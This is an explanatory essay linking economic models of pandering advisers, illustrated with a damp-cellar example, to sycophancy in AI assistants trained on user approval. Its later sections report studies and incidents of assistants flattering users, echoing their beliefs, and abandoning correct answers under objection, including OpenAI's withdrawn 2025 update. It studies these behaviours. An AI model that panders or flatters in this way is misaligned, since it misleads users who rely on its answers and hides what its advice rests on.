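# Do uninformed advisers pander, and do assistants trained on user approval learn to echo the user?

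## Advisers who want to be chosen, and assistants trained on approval

In economics, reputational cheap talk is advice that costs nothing to give and can't be proved, from an adviser who wants to be thought well informed. For example, a homeowner with a damp cellar is fairly sure that a pipe is leaking, but the cause could instead be groundwater coming through the wall. She consults two surveyors, one who has tested the wall and knows the answer and one who has tested nothing and is bluffing. She doesn't know which is which. Each gives a one-sentence answer, and she has to hire only one of them.

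The bluffer's obvious answer is "a pipe", because the homeowner expects to hear it. The informed surveyor has a problem when the true cause is groundwater, because she may at first doubt him. Economists have modelled such advisers since a 1990 paper by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) credits that paper with the first version of the theory. A common result is that advisers lean toward what the listener already believes. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) describes conditions under which they don't, and applies the result to AI chatbots whose answers people compare side by side. Companies do adjust their assistants according to which answers people like, so users of those assistants face a problem like the homeowner's.

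### The parts of an advice game

The homeowner is the chooser, and the surveyors are the advisers. Her prior is what she believes before hearing any advice, say 80 percent for a pipe and 20 percent for groundwater. A signal is private information about the true answer, which may be noisy. The informed surveyor's moisture readings are a signal, and so is the homeowner's own observation that the damp got worse after last week's rain.

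Bayes' rule gives the belief she should hold after taking a signal into account. Suppose the damp would get worse in a rainy week 60 percent of the time if the cause is groundwater, and 20 percent of the time, by coincidence, if it is a leaking pipe. She multiplies each prior by the matching chance, which gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the pipe and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for groundwater. The pipe's share of the total is 0.16 / 0.28, or about 57 percent, so she still thinks the pipe is more likely but is much less sure, down from 80 percent.

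The same arithmetic applies to beliefs about people. An adviser's reputation for accuracy is the chooser's belief that he is well informed. If the homeowner gives a surveyor an even chance of being informed, and thinks that informed surveyors never err and bluffers toss a coin, then finding out that the surveyor was right raises that chance from one half to two thirds. Finding out that he was wrong lowers it to zero. Ottaviani and Sørensen mention people whose livelihoods depend on such beliefs, including stock analysts, company directors hoping for reappointment and consultants who can charge more when clients think highly of them.

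Advice is cheap talk when the adviser gives up nothing by saying it and offers no proof. A surveyor who says "groundwater" and leaves is giving advice of this kind. If he also promises to refund the repair if he turns out to be wrong, his advice is no longer cheap talk, because the promise would cost him more on average if he were guessing.

Hörner and Onuchic call an adviser a quack if he is uninformed or knows less than his rival. A quack need not be malicious or wrong. If the homeowner's 80 percent is a fair estimate, a quack who says "a pipe" to everyone in her position will be right four times in five.

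In an equilibrium, each party's strategy is the best available given the others' strategies. Ignoring the homeowner's observation about the rain, suppose that the informed surveyor always tells the truth and the quack always says "a pipe". Whenever they disagree, the one who said "groundwater" must be the informed one, so she should hire him. The quack then gets the job 40 percent of the time, because the surveyors agree in the 80 percent of cases where a pipe is to blame and she tosses a coin, and he loses in the rest. If he said "groundwater" instead, he would get the job 90 percent of the time, because she would take him for the informed surveyor in all the pipe cases and toss a coin in the others. Always echoing the prior is therefore not an equilibrium strategy for a quack who faces an honest rival and a chooser who thinks the matter through. It may still work on a chooser who simply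 hires whoever agrees with her.

Games of this kind usually have more than one equilibrium. In one, which economists call babbling, both surveyors answer without regard to what they know. The homeowner may as well toss a coin, and as long as she does, neither surveyor gains by answering differently. Ottaviani and Sørensen's simplest example and Hörner and Onuchic's model both have a babbling equilibrium, as well as others in which the advice carries information. Hörner and Onuchic concentrate on the equilibrium that gives the chooser the best chance of picking the informed adviser, but this focus is not a prediction that people will end up there.

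### Pay for reputation and pay for being picked

What the adviser gains from a good reputation can take two forms. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model the chooser's belief is itself the reward. The adviser sends a message *m*, the chooser later observes the true state of affairs *x*, and she updates her belief about the adviser's ability *t*. The adviser's payoff is

W(m | x) = ∫ v(t) p(t | m, x) dt,

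where p(t | m, x) is her updated belief and v(t) is what it is worth to the adviser to have ability *t* in her eyes. Every small rise in her opinion pays a little more. In Hörner and Onuchic's model the adviser receives 1 if the chooser picks him and 0 if she does not, and her opinion matters only through that decision.

Suppose the homeowner ends up 60 percent sure that the first surveyor is the informed one. In the simplest version of payment by belief, the surveyors receive 0.6 and 0.4, while under payment by selection they receive 1 and 0. The more important difference appears when she is at exactly 50 percent. Payment by belief must then be equal, whatever the surveyors said. Payment by selection can still favour one answer over the other, because she must hire somebody and either choice is equally good for her. She might toss a coin, favour the answer she expected, or favour the one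 she didn't. Her habit is the tie rule, and surveyors who know it will take it into account when they decide what to say. Hörner and Onuchic attribute the difference between their result and the older ones to this freedom in choosing the tie rule; with a coin toss, the pull toward the prior comes back.

They suggest that a payoff based on beliefs about the adviser fits people who value esteem for its own sake, and that a payoff based on being selected fits cases where an opinion of the adviser matters because of a later choice, such as whom to hire, which news source to follow or which AI system to deploy. The boundary is not always sharp. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that their reputational payoff can stand for the value of the adviser's services in a later period. A consultant whose fees rise smoothly with reputation therefore has a payoff based on beliefs, even though clients also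 choose whether to hire.

The two models also differ in what the chooser knows when she judges the adviser. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, she has learned the truth by then, like a homeowner who has the wall opened before judging the surveyor. In Hörner and Onuchic's model, she has only an imperfect signal of her own, which is closer to the position of someone who rates a chatbot's answer a few seconds after reading it.

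### How an assistant is made

An AI assistant is a large language model (a program that produces text piece by piece) that a company has trained further to answer requests. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) describe the standard training sequence in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. In pre-training, the model first learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train it on selected pairs of requests and good responses. People or existing models write these responses, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Preference training then adjusts the model toward responses that people prefer to the alternatives.

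People cannot rate every response that a model produces during training, so developers often build a reward model, a second model that assigns a score to any response in its context. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, give the usual formula in their account of how Meta trained the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. If a response *a* has score r(a) and a response *b* has score r(b), the predicted probability that a rater prefers *a* is

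1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73 percent chance, and a two-point lead about 88 percent. The developers train the reward model on many pairs of answers from which a person has already chosen one, adjusting its scores so that the predicted probabilities fit those choices as closely as possible.

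The scores then guide reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's description, the assistant writes responses to a prompt, the training system rates them, and an update makes higher-rated kinds of response more likely and lower-rated kinds less likely. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs. Either way, the kinds of answers raters like become more frequent, whether or not anything in the model corresponds to a wish for approval like the surveyor's wish for the job.

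Approval is also only part of the reward. Besides whether users like the response, OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and agreement with its published rules of behaviour. Yang and colleagues note that some developers add a further stage that rewards answers a computer can verify. How far approval shapes an assistant depends on its weight relative to these other rewards.

### Where approval selects behaviour

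Pairwise ratings most closely resemble the homeowner's choice. A person sees two responses to the same request and marks the better one. Nie and colleagues based their main reward on trained annotators' rankings of how engaging responses were. According to a Wall Street Journal article reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), ChatGPT showed users head-to-head comparisons millions of times a day, and engineers trained GPT-4o on the results. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization". The public website LM Arena runs similar contests between companies' models, and according to the article, OpenAI paid close attention to its ranking there.

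Who does the rating matters as well. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a shorter printing of the same article, contrast one-click feedback from users with evaluations by professionals. In late 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked staff for "better use of user signals", meaning more of the former. (Signals in this sense are records of what users liked, and have nothing to do with private information about the true answer.)

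Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down rate a single response without comparing it to another. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists these ratings among the signals the company uses to teach its models how to behave. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that used the ratings as an extra reward, then withdrew it within days because the assistant had become too eager to please. OpenAI thought that several changes had together weakened its main reward signal, so the episode does not show the effect of the ratings alone.

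Nie and colleagues found that users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and to skip it when the assistant asked a clarifying question early on. A score built from those clicks therefore favoured pleasantries and long answers. Meta's team also tried predicting whether a user would reply within ten minutes or react with a heart. It kept only the thumbs-up and reply predictions, and used them to help pick training examples, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

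Companies run live tests later, when they have a version they might release. They give the new version to a random group of users, leave another group with the old one and compare what the two groups do. OpenAI looks at thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Its April 2025 update did well with the users who tried it, and the company released it although some expert testers had felt it was slightly off.

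Meta's tests ran for seven days, typically with a tenth of traffic in each group, and measured how regularly people used the characters and how much each user engaged with them. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on their predecessors, with gains of up to 8.8 percent on the first measure and 19.4 percent on the second. The exception was version 12. The reward model preferred its responses to the previous version's in 70.7 percent of comparisons on user conversations, yet the amount of use fell by 2.9 percent. Training had pushed the characters toward responses that scored well with the reward model but did not keep users more engaged. However, these characters were for entertainment and company, and neither measure shows whether anybody received a correct answer.

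Users can also switch to another model or leave for a competitor. In ChatGPT, a router decides which model handles each request, and according to the *GPT-5 system card*, OpenAI trains it on when users switch models, along with preference rates and measured correctness. Losing users to a competitor affects the whole product, and Altman's request for better use of user signals came as Google and Anthropic were taking market share. According to a Wall Street Journal report that To Vima reprinted in 2026, users protested so strongly when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 that the company quickly gave paying subscribers the old model back. Of all the approval signals, switching is the most like dismissing an adviser, but it is hard to interpret because people also switch for reasons unrelated to agreement, such as price, speed or features.

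Most of these signals record a reaction before the user can find out whether the answer was right, and a user with a firm prior may well like an answer that confirms it. But an assistant's agreeableness doesn't prove that training on approval caused it. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs, at successive stages of training in three openly documented models. After supervised fine-tuning and before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they would be after preference training. Does selection on approval produce an assistant that repeats the user's prior, and does it penalize one that doesn't?

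## Pandering, honest agreement and flattery

An adviser who agrees with the chooser may be pandering, or he may simply think she is right. To tell which, we have to compare what he says with what he believes after taking his own information into account. Cheng and Reshidi (2026) define sycophancy by this comparison in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, which models users who check some of an assistant's answers. Their definition also fits pandering by any adviser.

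### Distance from the prior

Suppose the homeowner with the damp cellar asks what the repair will cost. She expects £2,000, and the surveyor would have guessed the same before he looked. His inspection points to £5,000, but inspections are noisy, so his best estimate is a weighted average of the two figures. If he weights them equally, it is £3,500. Let *t* be the distance from the prior to his own assessment, here £1,500, and let *r(t)* be the distance from the prior to the figure he reports. He panders if

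|r(t)| < |t|

and exaggerates if |r(t)| > |t|. A report of £2,500 is pandering, and one of £4,500 is exaggeration. If he quoted the inspection's £5,000 as his estimate, he would be exaggerating too, because he himself expects the bill to be lower.

In Cheng and Reshidi's model, the weight on the adviser's signal is τ / (τ₀ + τ), where τ is the precision of the signal and τ₀ is the precision of the prior. A surveyor with cruder instruments, whose inspection deserved a weight of only one fifth, would honestly say £2,600. A better surveyor who was pandering might also say £2,600, and the homeowner couldn't tell the two apart from the figure alone.

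When the answer is a single word, honest advice can match the prior even if the evidence points the other way. A surveyor who knows only that the damp got worse after rain should still put the chance of a leaking pipe at 57 percent, so "a pipe" is his honest answer. If his tests lower that chance to 30 percent and he still says "a pipe", he is pandering. People can also pander partially. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) gives the example of an employee who has met the clients and is nearly certain that a deal will fail, but tells a boss who is convinced it will close that there is still hope.

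### An adviser who knows nothing

If a surveyor has tested nothing and shares the homeowner's prior, his own assessment is that prior, and *t* in the formula is zero. Strictly speaking, he can't pander, because no report can be closer to the prior than his assessment already is. Any estimate other than hers would be an exaggeration. When he says that a pipe is the most likely cause, he is giving his honest best guess.

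His fault is letting her think that he found this out. Suppose she thinks he tested the wall with a test that is right nine times in ten. By Bayes' rule, his answer of "a pipe" raises her belief from 80 to 97 percent (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for the pipe, against 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for groundwater). A warier homeowner might think there is an even chance that he is a quack who always says "a pipe", and assume that informed surveyors never err. Her belief would then rise to 89 percent. That is a fair estimate for somebody who can't tell the surveyors apart, but the quack knows that his answer adds no evidence, so the probability is still 80 percent. She may dig up the floor because he repeated her own guess.

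He could say "I don't know", which would leave her at 80 percent. He could also offer a labelled guess: "I haven't tested the wall, but in a house like this it's usually a pipe." That would also leave her at 80 percent, but it would help a homeowner who didn't know the usual causes. If he confidently echoes her view, he makes the same guess but hides where it came from. The quack has a reason to avoid both candid answers, because either one would show her that she should hire the other surveyor.

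All of this assumes that adviser and chooser share the same prior. The homeowner may be convinced that a neighbour is flooding her cellar on purpose, but even a surveyor who has tested nothing knows how rarely that happens. If he agreed with her, he would be going against what he knows, which is pandering. AI assistants are often in this position, because their training text usually contains something relevant to the question.

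### Other reasons to agree

The simplest reason for agreeing with a user is that the user is right, so a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself prove pandering. The accuracy of a particular answer doesn't show whether it was pandering either. The surveyor who put the chance of a leaking pipe at 30 percent but said "a pipe" was pandering even if a pipe turns out to be leaking. Du, Lyu and colleagues (2025) likewise hold in *Alignment Without Understanding* that a sycophantic answer may or may not be accurate.

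A user's opinion can also be evidence. Botas and colleagues give the example of a patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis, which nobody would call sycophantic. If the homeowner is a retired plumber, a surveyor who hasn't yet looked should give some weight to her suspicion of a pipe. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate this kind of reasonable updating from deference. They had language models estimate how likely an outcome was, such as how a negotiation would end, given a piece of evidence. They asked each question with no opinion attached, with an opinion attributed to a third party with an ordinary first name, and with the same opinion attributed to the user. They measured sycophancy as the shift in the estimate between the last two versions, which differ only in whose opinion it is.

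The shifts are in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability to that of its opposite. Attributing the opinion to the user instead of a third party added 0.069 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.163 for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Those shifts would raise a probability of 50 percent to about 52 and 76 percent, respectively. For GPT-4o-mini the total shift was 0.398, but 0.323 of it had already appeared with the third party's opinion. Without that control, the whole shift would have been mistaken for deference to the user.

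The control is imperfect. A user often knows more about the situation than a stranger does, so giving the user's view some extra weight may be reasonable. Atwell and colleagues also suspected that mentioning a third party's view could hint at the user's.

They also compared each model's answer with the belief it should have reached under Bayes' rule. They calculated that belief from the model's stated prior and its stated chances of seeing the evidence if the outcome does or doesn't occur, and counted the distance from its actual answer as error. The method doesn't need a correct answer, so it also works for moral questions. The user's opinion generally increased the error when a model had already reacted too strongly to the evidence. If the model had reacted too weakly, the opinion usually moved it closer to the calculated belief, which the researchers describe as being right for the wrong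 reason. However, the calculation includes only the original evidence, so a model that gave sensible weight to a knowledgeable user's opinion would also appear to be in error.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that much of models' agreement with users' factual errors comes from giving users' claims too much weight as evidence. They added a false claim to multiple-choice questions that four frontier models had answered correctly. The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, but far more often still when it came from an apparently credible source. In some trials, they told the models that the user would see the answer, and in others that only an independent grader would. The user's claim had about the same effect either way. This is evidence against the idea that the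 models agree to win the reader's approval in the moment, although a habit of agreeing learned in training might well persist when the user won't see the answer.

An assistant that is reluctant to agree may also disregard advice from a good source. In a comparison where half of the suggested answers were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, the rates were 27 and 98 percent.

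Flattery differs from pandering in what the listener wants. The homeowner wants a dry cellar, and she likes hearing "a pipe" because it makes the surveyor sound competent. If she learned he had ignored his own readings, she would dismiss him. Someone who enjoys agreement for its own sake might keep him on. Du and colleagues cite studies in which people liked a computer's flattery even when they recognized it as insincere. Flattery can also be unrelated to the question. An assistant that tells a user she is perceptive and then gives its honest estimate has flattered her without pandering.

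A partisan adviser wants a particular decision. A surveyor who sells pumps, for example, will be tempted to say "groundwater" whatever the homeowner expects. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, use the word pandering for a similar distortion. Their adviser ranks the available projects as the listener does, but he gains nothing if she rejects them all. He doesn't care whether she thinks him well informed. In their example, project one is worth 1 or 7 to both of them and project two is worth 4 or 6, with even chances, and only the adviser knows the values. The listener can refuse both and keep something worth, say, 5.2. If the adviser always named the better project, a recommendation of project one would mean a value of 7, while a recommendation of project two would mean 5 on average, and she would refuse it. So when the projects are worth 1 and 4, he recommends project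 one a third of the time, although it is worse. This raises the average value of project two when he recommends it to 5.2, which matches what she gets by refusing, so she is willing to accept some of those recommendations. He leans toward the project that looks better once he has recommended it, even though its average value beforehand was lower (4 against 5).

### Yes men

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993), the listener rewards agreement because she has no better way to judge the work, not because she enjoys it or has any particular reason to trust it. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes the basic model. A manager needs an estimate of some quantity. A worker can investigate it, and the harder he works, the more accurate his estimate will be. The manager also has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn the true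 figure, she can reward careful work only by paying the worker according to how close his estimate comes to hers.

Suppose the worker is forecasting next year's sales, and his research supports a figure of 14,000. If he has no idea what the manager thinks, his best guess at her figure is also 14,000, because her errors are as likely to be high as low. He reports it honestly, and the pay scheme works. If he then learns that she expects 10,000, he will earn the most by reporting 10,000. A vague rumour about her opinion would move his report part of the way towards it. He also has a reason to spend his time finding out what she thinks instead of studying the market, and she ends up paying him to repeat her opinion.

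The manager therefore faces a trade-off between effort and honesty. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better without incentive pay, so that its workers have reason to stay honest, and that the incentive to conform is likely to make decisions more centralized. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that the trade-off isn't inevitable, because under the best possible contract the worker both makes the effort and reports truthfully.

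A person who rates an assistant's answer without being able to check it is in much the same position as the manager, though a thumbs-up is a far cruder incentive than a well-designed contract. In this model, a manager ought to hide her opinion until the report is in, but Hanson's post objects that real managers with yes men tend to make their views known. Hanson suggests that they may want to display dominance, or that their own superiors may judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. The objection also applies to assistants, because users often state their view when they ask a question, so the assistant doesn't need to guess it.

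### What counts as sycophancy

AI researchers use "sycophancy" to cover many of these behaviours. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five main ways of measuring it. One gives the model a description of the user, and another asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. A changed answer may be legitimate personalization in the first test, and may show only that the model's answers are unstable in the second. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the behaviour as sycophantic. Batzner and colleagues recommend more neutral terms, such as "agreeableness bias", when such evidence is missing.

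*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) has since provided a questionnaire to measure those perceptions. They are a good guide to flattery that annoys people but a poor guide to pandering, because a user who doesn't know what information the adviser had can't tell that the advice departs from it, and the most successful panderer seems well informed.

Specialists disagree about which behaviours count as sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). About 94 percent of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem. But only about 18 percent of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between the behaviours. The rest came from differences between the experts and from noise. The ratings averaged over all 106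 experts were very reliable, so the field has a stable collective ranking, though any one researcher's ratings may differ widely from it.

The experts agreed most readily about behaviour toward a user's positions. They gave the highest rating to abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, and they rated subtle support for the user's view, such as selective evidence, about as sycophantic as open agreement (1.20 and 1.13 on average). They were more divided about behaviour toward the user as a person. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, but deference through tone or softened criticism scored close to neutral. Ye and colleagues had trouble placing one item in either group. It describes an assistant that sounds as certain as the user does, whatever the evidence, which is very close to the quack's confident echo.

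These differences affect how companies' models rank. According to Ye and colleagues, the benchmark SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual objections, ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic model it covered. ELEPHANT, which tests for emotional validation and acceptance of the user's framing, ranked Gemini the least sycophantic.

Botas and colleagues measure something much closer to pandering. They wrote prompts about 349 factual claims, varying how strongly the user seemed to believe each one and removing prompts that contained new evidence. Other language models estimated how much confidence the user's prompt and the assistant's reply each expressed. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply's confidence on the user's, with both measured in log odds. In August 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had the highest score among current flagship models, at 28. At that rate, if the user's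 apparent confidence rises from 50 to 90 percent, the reply's rises from 50 to about 65 percent. Claude Fable 5 scored about zero in conversation, but 19 when the user assigned it a task that took the claim for granted. The method doesn't require knowing the model's own assessment, but it would miss a model that gave every user the same popular falsehood.

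## Why wanting to look accurate pulls reports toward the prior

Prendergast's yes man repeats his manager's opinion because she can judge his forecast only against her own. Ottaviani and Sørensen model an adviser whose forecast the chooser can later compare with the actual outcome, such as sales. In the basic version, he doesn't know his own ability any better than she does. They find that he usually has a reason to misreport despite the later comparison, and in their main examples the misreport leans toward what she already expected.

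### Two possible answers

In the simplest case, there are two states of the world and two signals. An adviser of ability *t* receives the correct signal with probability (1 + t)/2, so his signal is no better than a coin toss if his ability is 0 and always right if it is 1. Nobody knows *t*, so he and the chooser both use its expected value, *E*, and estimate that his signal is right with probability (1 + E)/2.

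Suppose that the homeowner with the damp cellar expects her surveyor to report his test result honestly. If the report later proves right, she will think better of him, and if it proves wrong, she will think worse of him. He therefore does best to name whichever cause he now considers more likely. Let *q* be the prior probability of a leaking pipe, and suppose that his test points to groundwater. By Bayes' rule, he considers groundwater at least as likely as a pipe if

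(1 − q)(1 + E)/2 ≥ q(1 − E)/2,

which simplifies to q ≤ (1 + E)/2. The same reasoning for a test that points to a pipe gives q ≥ (1 − E)/2. He will report both results honestly only if

(1 − E)/2 ≤ q ≤ (1 + E)/2.

For example, suppose his ability is equally likely to be 0 or 0.8. Then *E* is 0.4, his test is right 70 percent of the time, and he reports its result honestly for priors from 30 to 70 percent. If the homeowner's prior for a pipe is 60 percent and the test points to groundwater, he puts the chance of a pipe at 39 percent and says "groundwater". If her prior is 80 percent, he puts the chance of a pipe at 63 percent after the same test result, so he says "a pipe".

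The adviser gains substantially by saying "a pipe" when the prior probability of a pipe is 80 percent and his test points to groundwater. A homeowner who trusts the report will afterwards put the chance that he has the higher ability at 64 percent if he was right and 17 percent if he was wrong. He can therefore expect her estimate to average 47 percent if he says "a pipe" and 34 percent if he reports the test result.

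"A pipe" is an honest best guess but a false report of the test, and either way she doesn't learn what the test showed. Suppose she consults two such surveyors separately, and both say "a pipe" even though their tests point to groundwater. Honest reports of the two results would have lowered her belief in a pipe from 80 to 42 percent, and she would have left the floor alone.

She won't be misled if she understands the surveyors' incentives. She will know that they always say "a pipe", so the answer will change neither her belief about the cellar nor her opinion of them. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this uninformative outcome, called babbling, is the only equilibrium when the prior is outside the honest range. Inside the range there are three equilibria: honesty, babbling, and one in which the adviser always reports the expected signal truthfully but reports the unexpected one only some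 of the time. In the third, with a prior of 60 percent and the abilities above, he would report a groundwater result two thirds of the time.

The honest range also narrows as expected ability falls. If *E* is 0.1, the range runs from 0.45 to 0.55, and if *E* is zero, it shrinks to a single point. Poorly informed advisers are therefore the least likely to contradict a chooser who has a firm opinion, although in this version of the model they don't know they are poorly informed.

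### Following the adviser who spoke first

Another adviser's answer can push the prior outside the honest range. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) describes managers who copy each other's investments and ignore their own information because they worry about their reputations in the labour market. In the paper's model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest, and the market judges each by the decision and the profits that follow.

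Suppose, as in the cellar example, that an investment has a 60 percent prior chance of success and each manager's signal is right 70 percent of the time. The first manager receives a good signal and invests, which raises everybody's estimate to 78 percent. The second receives a bad signal, which cancels out the first and brings her estimate back to 60 percent. She still thinks success is more likely than failure, so she invests to protect her reputation. If success would earn £1 million and failure would lose £2 million, the project is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above two thirds, so an owner who could see both signals would turn it down.

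Scharfstein and Stein thought this result required able managers to tend to make the same mistakes, so that a manager who contradicts a colleague makes both of them look less able. In a comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that this assumption matters only in a special case. Scharfstein and Stein had chosen a prior at which a manager learns nothing about her ability from her signal alone. In the example above, that prior is 50 percent. The first manager's good signal would raise the estimate to exactly 70 percent, the edge of the honest range, and a second manager with a bad signal would be indifferent between investing and not. Correlated mistakes give her a reason to invest. With almost any other prior, herding is certain to start in a long enough line of managers, even if their signals are independent.

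People may also copy each other without caring about reputation, because the decisions they have seen outweigh their own information. Economists call this statistical herding. An investor who follows others for this reason wants to make money, whereas Scharfstein and Stein's manager may invest in a project she expects to lose money.

### Finer answers

Honesty is possible in the two-state case partly because the adviser can't tell a small lie. He has to report either his signal or its opposite, and within the honest range the opposite is clearly worse for him. Most real questions, such as what a repair will cost, let him shade his answer slightly.

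In the previous section's example, the homeowner expects a bill of £2,000, the inspection points to £5,000, and the surveyor weights the two equally, which gives a best estimate of £3,500. Suppose she asks for the inspection's figure and believes whatever he tells her. She will judge him by how close that figure comes to the final bill, because better surveyors get closer readings. He expects the bill to be about £3,500, so he wants her to think the inspection gave that figure. Ottaviani and Sørensen report that when beliefs follow a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve, presenting his best estimate as his reading is exactly the best lie. She will then average £3,500 with her own £2,000 and budget for £2,750.

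If she learns that surveyors do this, she can translate £3,500 back into £5,000. But a surveyor who expects her to translate will say £2,750, so that she takes his reading to be £3,500. Each time she corrects for this, he has a reason to lower his figure further, so fully honest reporting is never stable.

Ottaviani and Sørensen prove a general version of this result. An adviser with signal *s* who sends message *m* expects a payoff of

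V(m | s) = ∫ W(m | x) q(x | s) dx,

where W(m | x) is the value of his reputation if the truth turns out to be *x*, and q(x | s) is his own belief about *x*. Honesty requires that *m = s* gives the highest payoff for every signal he might receive. They show that when signals are continuous and say something about ability, this condition generically fails, even over a small range of signals. Generically means that where it does hold, a tiny change in the prior or in the value of a reputation is enough to break it.

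The pull toward the prior has at least two exceptions. In one, the surveyor either reads the exact bill or gets a meaningless number, and doesn't know which. Reporting the reading is his only chance of being exactly right. In the other, the chooser has no prior expectation, so no answer is safer than any other. Payments tied to the report could also restore honesty if somebody could verify what the adviser said.

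The adviser gains by shading his report toward what an able adviser would be more likely to have seen, and the direction of that shading depends on the model. In the repair example, a reading far from £2,000 is more likely to come from a careless inspection, so he shades his report toward £2,000. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that the pull is always toward the expected value in this kind of model, where signals scatter evenly around the truth and the prior has a single peak, but they don't claim that it is universal.

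Some information still gets through, but only in coarse form. When beliefs are normally distributed, there is an equilibrium in which the surveyor says only whether his reading was above or below what the homeowner expected. If her uncertainty about the bill and his typical error are both £1,000 (as standard deviations), "higher than you think" would raise her estimate to about £2,560, whether his reading was £2,100 or £5,000. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2002) studies an adviser whose signals vary continuously in strength and finds that no equilibrium has more than two messages, so he can convey the direction of his information but not its strength.

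In such an equilibrium the chooser's estimates are right on average, because she knows how the surveyor picks his words, though a surveyor who read £5,000 has understated his case and one who read £2,100 has overstated it. Reports lean systematically toward the prior when the chooser takes them at face value, and Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that the incentive to deviate may explain real advice to listeners who are not fully rational.

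Competition among advisers doesn't necessarily weaken this pull toward the prior. When several advisers with independent signals speak simultaneously, each provably behaves exactly as they would alone, even if each wants to look better than the others. The proof requires payoffs that depend smoothly on the chooser's beliefs, so it doesn't cover a chooser who gives the whole reward to the adviser she thinks is better.

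### Imitating a better source

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) describes a second way reports can be pulled toward the prior, in which a weak source imitates a strong one. A news outlet knows whether it is excellent or ordinary, but its readers don't, and an ordinary outlet wants to pass for excellent.

Suppose readers give the first of two accounts of an event an 80 percent chance of being true. A perfect source always reports the true account, so it names the first one 80 percent of the time. An ordinary source whose information is right 70 percent of the time would, if honest, name it 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 percent of the time. If readers think that the two kinds of source are equally common and that both are honest, they will put the chance that a source is perfect at 56 percent after it names the first account and at 34 percent after it names the second.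 Readers therefore think better of a source that agrees with them, even without learning which account is true, because a perfect source is more likely to agree with them than an ordinary one.

The ordinary source therefore has a reason to suppress reports that would surprise its readers. But if it suppressed all of them, an unexpected report could come only from a perfect source, and it would want to send one. In equilibrium it must name the favoured account exactly as often as a perfect source does. If it misreports a fraction *σ* of its contrary signals,

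0.62 + 0.38σ = 0.8,

so *σ* is about 47 percent. At that rate neither answer affects its reputation.

The less accurate a source is, the more it has to misreport. A source that is right 90 percent of the time would misreport 23 percent of its contrary signals. A source with no information would ignore its signals and name the favoured account 80 percent of the time. It would name the unlikely account the other 20 percent of the time, because always naming the favoured one would reveal that it had no information.

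The ordinary news source differs from the surveyor in two ways. It knows its own quality, while the surveyor doesn't know how good he is. It would also lean toward the prior even if nobody ever found out the truth, whereas the surveyor repeats the prior because that gives him the best chance of being right.

### What later checks change

Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less bias when readers receive independent evidence about what happened. Hörner and Onuchic summarize the result as saying that outlets pander most when their audiences have few other sources of information.

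If readers have a milder prior of 60 percent and never learn the truth, an ordinary source with 70 percent accuracy would misreport about 13 percent of its contrary signals. When the truth does come out, a source that was wrong can't be perfect, so its reputation falls to zero. If these readers initially give the source an even chance of being perfect, and the truth comes out at least a third of the time, the ordinary source does best to report every signal honestly.

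But a check rewards the source for being right, which encourages honest reporting only if the source's own evidence can outweigh the prior. When readers start out 80 percent confident in the favoured account, an ordinary source with a contrary signal still thinks that account is 63 percent likely, as the surveyor did. If the truth always came out, the source would misreport about 81 percent of its contrary signals in equilibrium, up from 47 percent with no check. It would still report the rest honestly, because a correct surprise impresses readers so much that the risk is sometimes worth taking. More checking therefore reduces conformity when opinion is divided, but can increase it when opinion is firm.

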